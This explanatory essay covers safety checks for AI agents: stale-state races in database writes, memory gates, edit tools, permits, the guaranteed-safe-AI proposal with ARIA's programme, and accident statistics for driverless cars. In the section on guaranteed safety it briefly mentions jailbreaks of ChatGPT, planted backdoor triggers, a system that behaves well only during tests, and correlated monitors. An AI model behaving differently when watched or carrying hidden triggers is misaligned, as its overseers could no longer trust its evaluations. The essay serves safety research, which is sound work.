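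With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The first drop is about three of the 66 tasks, which could easily be chance. The shorter gap is more convincing. If other people's changes arrive at random, about 95 per cent fewer will fall within a gap that is 95 per cent shorter. Shortening the gap protects less against someone who times a change deliberately.

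*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of closing the gap completely. Agents performed sixteen kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database, such as granting a permission or approving a set of data for use. A second program changed something between the agent's last look and its write. Some changes made the write unsafe, such as the data failing a test, while others were harmless, such as a new entry for auditors. Each method in the table went through 3,520 trials.

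| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Write only if the record's version number is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Write only if the safety conditions are true | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check it, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |
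| Check permission in another system, then write if the other conditions are true | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

When the second program always made its change after the separate check, that check was no better than none. This shows that a separate check can fail, but not how often it does. When the second program made its changes at random times, a separate check just before the write left at most 0.2 per cent of attempts unsafe, compared with 66.0 per cent in one busy setting without a fresh check. A late check therefore removes nearly all of the risk from accidental changes, but it can't support a guarantee.

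The version check was reliable only if the surrounding software stored the version number. When the check used the number in the model's own proposal, 4.9 per cent of writes were unsafe, because some small models miscopied the number and occasionally happened to write the new one. The model should therefore not supply the evidence used to check its own action.

Zheng and colleagues also added five hazards that their safety conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval. The method that checked those conditions allowed the unsafe write every time. The cruder version check stopped three of the five because it reacted to any change in the record. Precise conditions interfere less with harmless work, but they protect only against hazards that someone has thought of.

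### Is one layer ever enough?

The three-layer proposal calls safety checks in a single layer "categorically insufficient" on the grounds that an early check lacks information that becomes available only later, so it can't determine what happens then. Before the care robot sets off, two runs with the same plan look identical, even if the corridor is clear in one and closed in the other. Once the robot reaches the corridor, it can detect whether the way is clear, but how the movement will go is still unknown.

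This is a good reason not to rely on checking plans alone, but a database write that succeeds only if the safety conditions are true is a counterexample to the general claim. A single statement both checks the permission, the state of the record and whether someone has already made the change, and makes the change, so there is no movement afterwards to monitor. Moving the permission check into a separate system raised the share of unsafe writes from zero to 9.1 per cent.

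The group anticipates this kind of objection and replies that a single component that makes all the necessary checks still contains the three layers and merely hides the boundaries between them. That is fair for a component that works through the checks in stages, but the database checks everything at once. If every sufficient check counts as three layers, the claim becomes true by definition and no longer helps an engineer decide how many components to build.

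The controller in the braking example relied on a worst-case check, but the car could still drive, and it was safe as long as the value for its brakes was correct. This counts against the group's view that such checks are too cautious for practical use.

These objections don't refute the narrower claim that a check can't guarantee an outcome that depends on facts it neither observes nor constrains. One check may be enough for a single database record, but a robot operating among people needs several.

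### Checking before the action

The most obvious remedy is to check again just before acting, but an agent that rechecks everything wastes time and can still be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a customer's address that an agent stored sixty days ago in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* They argue that whether the agent needs to check the address depends on the parcel it is sending as well as on the memory.

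Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the address is out of date, and asking the customer costs 50 pence in time and annoyance. If the parcel contains documents that cost £2 to replace, the expected loss is 10 pence, so the agent should send it without asking. If it contains a £2,000 laptop, the expected loss is £100, so the agent should ask. But the customer's answer may be wrong. If such answers are right nine times out of ten, a confirmation lowers the chance of a wrong address from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, which leaves an expected loss of about £12. If the parcel is valuable enough, even a confirmed address is too risky. The agent should then decline to send it and needn't ask, because no answer would change its decision.

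The paper tests this idea on simulated tasks in which many of the agent's memories had become false. When the agent acted without checking, 66.67 per cent of cases were harmful. When it checked everything it could, 23.67 per cent were still harmful, because no tool could check some of the facts and some tools gave unreliable answers. A gate that weighed the likely harm against the resources each check would use reduced this figure to zero, but it let only 44.17 per cent of proposed actions proceed. On a second measure, called raw harm, the gate's result was still 7.03 per cent.

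Some actions also make failure easier to detect than others. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared ways of telling a program which part of a file to change, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. When a file had shifted by a single line, 99.1 per cent of the edits that gave line numbers damaged it without any error message. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7 per cent of the time even in an untouched file, because several functions had the same name.

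Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place. They succeeded only 17.6 per cent of the time after the file had changed, but when they failed, the agent received an error message and could try again. An editing tool that Althoubi built to refuse any uncertain match made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials.

Althoubi also built a checker for operating-system commands. It detected 95.8 per cent of invalid commands but wrongly rejected 10.0 per cent of valid ones. When it checked only the command's grammar and whether the program existed, it had no false alarms but missed half the errors. The checker assumes that the computer carries out each command faithfully. It also doesn't check whether a command is a good idea, so it can accept a valid command that deletes the wrong folder.

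### Confirming, undoing and stopping

**Reading back the effect** of an action, the check missing from the Gemini CLI session, can reveal a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. But it comes too late to prevent harm, and it can mislead. Suppose an agent makes a payment and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent then checks a copy of the records that is a few seconds old, sees no payment and pays again. A common solution is to give each payment a unique number, so that the bank recognises the second request as a repeat. Reading back also misses side effects that haven't appeared yet, and a faulty sensor may give the same wrong answer twice.

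**Atomic transactions** combine a check and a change so that nothing can come between them, but they protect only what the transaction includes. Zheng and colleagues tested this with an agent that deletes a file only if no other job refers to it. Their database stored the references in a separate table from the file. Adding "no references" to the conditions stopped the deletion when a reference already existed, but when another program was adding one at the same moment, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. The errors stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock before doing anything. They would return if a program ignored the lock. A database transaction also can't include actions outside the database, such as sending an email or moving a car.

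**Reversible actions** make it less important to be right the first time. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, only two of which deal mainly with changes that happen between checking an action and executing it. One system in the survey runs an agent's actions in a sealed-off environment, or sandbox, and can undo each action as a unit. In its developers' own tests, it intercepted every high-risk command and every reversal succeeded. Another system saves and restores the agent's environment in a few milliseconds, which is fast enough to save it before every step.

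Reversal works only for changes inside the sandbox. It can't recall an email that someone has read or undo half a second of acceleration. Somebody also has to notice the mistake while a saved copy still exists, so delayed side effects are especially hard to reverse. Restoring an old copy may erase work that other people have done since.

**Stopping when a tool breaks its contract** prevents one failure from spreading to later steps. If a tool has a contract like those in Soteria, software can check the tool's result against the contract's terms. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ToolGate, which adds a tool's result to the agent's trusted records only if it meets the stated conditions. This catches missing or malformed results, but not false ones that meet the conditions. Stopping halfway through a task can also do harm, for example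 when money has left one account but not yet reached the other.

Whether an agent repeats an unsafe action also depends on what it learns when software blocks the action. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues blocked writes that had become unsafe and measured how often agents tried them again. Agents did so 48.2 per cent of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and then saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, but 1.6 per cent of the time when they learned which condition had failed and what the current value was.

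### What an authorised action leaves open

Wu and colleagues combine several of these remedies in a specification called EBL-Core, which sets conditions for authorizing an agent to carry out one particular action. In their example, a company's finance department asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 units of the digital currency USDC. The agent proposes to send 7,500 to an approved recipient. The system checks the proposal against two sets of policies and requires evidence of the balance and the approvals. It then issues a permit for that exact transfer, valid once and for a limited time. If anyone changes the recipient, the permit no longer works.

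The final check, the use of the permit and the transfer must happen as one indivisible step. Wu and colleagues rule out a second check followed by an action that something else could interrupt, the arrangement that failed in the database experiment. In each of 100 trials of a small prototype, 32 requests tried to use the same permit at once, and exactly one succeeded.

They are also unusually clear about what such an authorisation does not establish:

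- that the recorded request matches what the person wanted;
- that the evidence is true;
- that the policy is right;
- that there is no other route to the same effect;
- that the tool carries out the approved action faithfully;
- that the outcome is correct.

Wu and colleagues work for a vendor, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, so evidence that EBL-Core is useful in practice should come from elsewhere. Their list of limits is more credible, because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate them. The list covers most of the failures that can follow a sound decision. For example, an authorised transfer of 7,500 can still overdraw the account if the recorded balance was false, or reach the wrong person if the payment software has a fault.

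## Can outcomes in the open world be guaranteed?

The proof that a car stops before an obstacle is about an outcome, but its model contains only a car and an obstacle. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to prove outcomes for AI systems that drive in traffic, help in people's homes or design molecules. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to meet exceptionally strict safety standards, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems that could do as much damage should meet standards at least as strict.

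They also explain why they don't rely on a guarantee about decisions. A developer could require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a language model's beliefs are hard to read reliably. A guarantee about outcomes avoids this problem because separate software checks each output the AI system proposes and lets it through only after establishing that its effects are acceptable. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the system had bad intentions.

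Developers currently rely mainly on tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Testers can miss serious faults. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden fault that is almost impossible to find without knowing what triggers it. Test results predict a system's later behaviour only if later inputs resemble the test inputs. A system that recognises a test could behave well only during tests. Powerful AI systems will also create situations that nobody has tested.

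Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model mathematically describes the effects of each possible output. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the output satisfies the specification in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

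Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and simplified models proven to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. A system can combine several kinds, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

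Engineers already write specifications for robots and drones, such as requiring a drone to stay within a certain region. Harm in general is much harder to define. A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a powerful system optimises for it.

Proofs are hard to find, but a program of only a few hundred lines can check one. Developers could therefore use AI to search for proofs without having to trust the AI.

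The world model must also represent uncertainty, whether or not anyone can put a probability on it. Suppose measurements show that 99 cars in 100 brake at 5 m/s² and the rest at 4. A verifier can calculate with these probabilities, which represent Bayesian uncertainty. But nobody can give a reliable probability that a particular pedestrian will step into the road, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The model can handle this by listing everything the pedestrian might do, and the verifier must then prove the property for every possibility.

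The model itself may also be wrong. If the probability of this is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives 90.5 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 36.8 per cent for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass again or switch to a safe mode. Each period then has a stronger guarantee, but the figure for ten periods of 1,000 steps is still 36.8 per cent. Renewal improves this only if each new check uses fresh observations to correct the model. The proof doesn't provide ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world.

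### A machine that makes DNA

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it will soon be feasible to build DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A synthesiser builds a strand of DNA letter by letter from a customer's order. The table shows how the three parts apply to an imaginary synthesiser that makes strands of 1,000 letters.

| Part | In the synthesiser |
|---|---|
| World model | Customers may order anything. The machine gets each letter wrong with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. |
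| Specification | No strand that the machine makes is within 10 letters of a sequence on a list of dangerous ones. |
| Verifier | It proves that the control program accepts an order only if it differs from every listed sequence by more than 20 letters, and that this satisfies the specification. |

The second half of the verifier's task concerns the machine's mistakes. If the machine makes at most 10 mistakes in a strand, the strand differs from the order by at most 10 letters. The order differs from every listed sequence by more than 20 letters, so the strand differs from each of them by more than 10. In this model, the probability of more than 10 mistakes in one strand is about 1 in 100 million. A machine that makes a million strands a year therefore has at most about a 1 per cent chance per year of breaking the specification. The true chance is far lower, because the mistakes would also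 have to turn the order into something close to a listed sequence.

This example handles both kinds of uncertainty by assigning a probability to the mistakes and proving the result for every order a customer could place. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine. Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose building such machines from components that are guaranteed to reveal tampering.

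The guaranteed outcome concerns only which molecules leave the machine. People could still fall ill, because a dangerous sequence may be missing from the list. The paper also proposes a more ambitious version that would reject any sequence with too high a risk of harmful use. This version would need a world model that describes how molecular structure relates to disease.

### Objections and replies

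The best-known objection comes from Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Much of the RNA in the human body is still unknown, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry. Defenders reply that a biosafety board could decide which sequences are safe, so the machine would only have to keep to the board's list. This reply answers the objection for the list-based version of the machine but not for the more ambitious version.

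Critics also doubt that physics and people can be modelled accurately. The doubts that Fisher, Dennis and Webster had about modelling a robot's surroundings apply even more strongly to a whole human body or the readers of a chatbot's answers. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

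Supporters of outcome guarantees mainly reply that a model can be conservative. What actually happens must be among the possibilities the model allows, but the model doesn't have to predict it exactly. For example, showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell might be enough to show that it can't infect people, without simulating a body. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and supporters accept that a full version is beyond current methods.

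Conservatism can also make a system useless. Suppose a car's model treats it as possible that any pedestrian standing two metres from the car's path will step out at 3 m/s. The car would have two-thirds of a second to stop. Even with no reaction time, braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in time only if it were travelling at about 12 km/h or less. To drive faster past a crowded pavement, the car needs a model that rules out some things pedestrians can do, and that model will sometimes be wrong.

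Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs only one route that works and can correct its course as events unfold, whereas a verifier has to rule out every route to harm. The planner's model may also be impossible for humans to inspect.

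Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the proposal hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on identifying threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

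Both are right, but how much the move achieves depends on the case. For the list-based synthesiser, engineers and biologists know how to investigate the remaining questions, which are whether the error rate is right, whether the list is complete and whether anyone has tampered with the machine. The proof shows that no combination of orders creates another problem. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the world model would have to predict what people do with its answers, which is about as hard as the original problem.

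Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a small language model is far too large for current verification tools. This limit doesn't affect the central proposal, which is to verify the system's outputs, not its internals. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) advises against trying to prove a whole model correct and recommends verifying the parts on which safety depends. It cites a proof that covers both a neural network that controls emergency braking and a model of the vehicle.

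Dalrymple and colleagues also rely on runtime monitoring, which would hand control to a trusted backup system if observations contradicted the world model. For a car, the backup would have its own world model with weaker assumptions and a smaller set of safety rules, while a synthesiser can just stop. But an alarm may come too late, as in the example of the car with weak brakes, and switching to a safe mode doesn't help once irreversible harm has occurred.

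Some critics say that a real guarantee would make a monitor unnecessary, which is a disagreement about what "guarantee" means. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word even for a limit on the probability of harm in a given model, and in some cases for an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computing. Someone who takes it to mean that harm cannot happen would call both of these estimates, however good the modelling. A working example could settle the separate, practical question of whether anyone can build a conservative model of human behaviour that still lets a system do useful work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 research agenda, includes guaranteed safety by design but describes such world models as still challenging to construct.

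### What Safeguarded AI had delivered by late 2026

The largest attempt to build a working example is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally aimed to show, in at least one narrow field such as balancing an electricity grid, that AI with quantitative safety guarantees could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for the applications part of the programme in April 2025.

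The plan then changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme abandoned its plan to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for this went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

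Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", but timely international agreement had become less likely. Ammann expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027.

In December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reported no working system with a guarantee about physical outcomes. According to the page, a team working on drug supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It was working with industrial partners to build and test systems. Eight new projects were sharing £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Some of the theory projects had closed and others were still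 active, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The theory projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models and specifications.

ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly, not because a world model had proved inadequate, so the change doesn't show that the original idea fails. But the programme now concentrates on software, where the world is easiest to model, which leaves the harder claim about physical systems largely untested.

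Earlier work on verified software is encouraging. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes an American military programme that produced verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers couldn't break into the software. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. In 2025, general-purpose AI models could already write code with a proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark using one proof language, but only 27 per cent using another language.

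AI has therefore made the verifier's work much easier. Hatfield-Dodds's main doubts are about the world model, where the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ammann writes that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against" and its assumptions, and that these are still hard to get right for a real system.

### Counting accidents

Another way to support a claim about outcomes is to let a system, such as a self-driving car, operate and count what goes wrong. This needs no world model, because driving on real streets involves everything a model might leave out, including faulty sensors and careless drivers.

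Suppose an accident has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no accidents in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, we need enough trials that a rate of p would produce no accidents at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is approximately e^(−np), so np must be at least −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. We therefore need about

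n = 3/p

trials without an accident.

Human drivers on American roads are involved in roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car's rate is lower, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). If one death occurred, it would need about 435 million miles in total. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once per million miles. By the same calculation, we can be only 63 per cent confident of this. To reach 95 per cent, the car would have to drive three million miles without needing its test driver.

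Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. That is close to the distance in the calculation, which applies only if no crash in those miles killed anyone. Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone died. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets.

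Less severe crashes are more common and so provide stronger evidence. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 crashes where about 1,025 would have been expected. If such crashes occur independently, a count of 185 would vary by chance by about 27 either way, so the reduction is much too large to be luck. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so these figures are evidence about outcomes, not about the quality of the cars' decisions.

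Waymo calculated these figures itself, but an independent study also found a large reduction. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two reductions may differ partly because they are based on different sets of crashes and miles.

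### When the record stops applying

An accident record supports a prediction only if the future resembles the past. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that the independent study's result differed in one city. An average can hide such differences. Suppose a fleet drove 275 million miles without a death, but only 1 per cent of them in snow. From those 2.75 million miles, the company could conclude only that the death rate in snow was below about 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human average. The record would therefore be of little help in predicting the risk of expanding to a snowy city.

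Driverless cars can also change their surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to them. An attacker who finds a weakness will exploit it repeatedly, so the previous accident rate will no longer hold.

Changes to the software raise a similar problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that the count of miles driven may have to start again after an update. If engineers can show that an update affects only parking, for example, the miles driven on open roads still count. But showing this requires an argument about how the software works, so the evidence no longer comes from counting miles alone.

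Counting is least useful for events that must not happen even once. Showing that a laboratory's chance of releasing a deadly pathogen is below one in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 years without a release. Observing 30,000 laboratories for one year would be quicker, but if they all used the same AI system, one fault could affect them all. A release could also happen during the trial, and that is the disaster the evidence was meant to prevent.

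Engineers can estimate very small risks by testing components separately. Suppose a dangerous order gets through only if two detectors both miss it. About 3,000 tests of each detector without a miss would support a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each one. If their errors are independent, fewer than one dangerous order in a million will get past both. Showing this directly would take about three million tests. But the calculation fails if the detectors tend to miss the same orders, as with two monitors built on the same language model.
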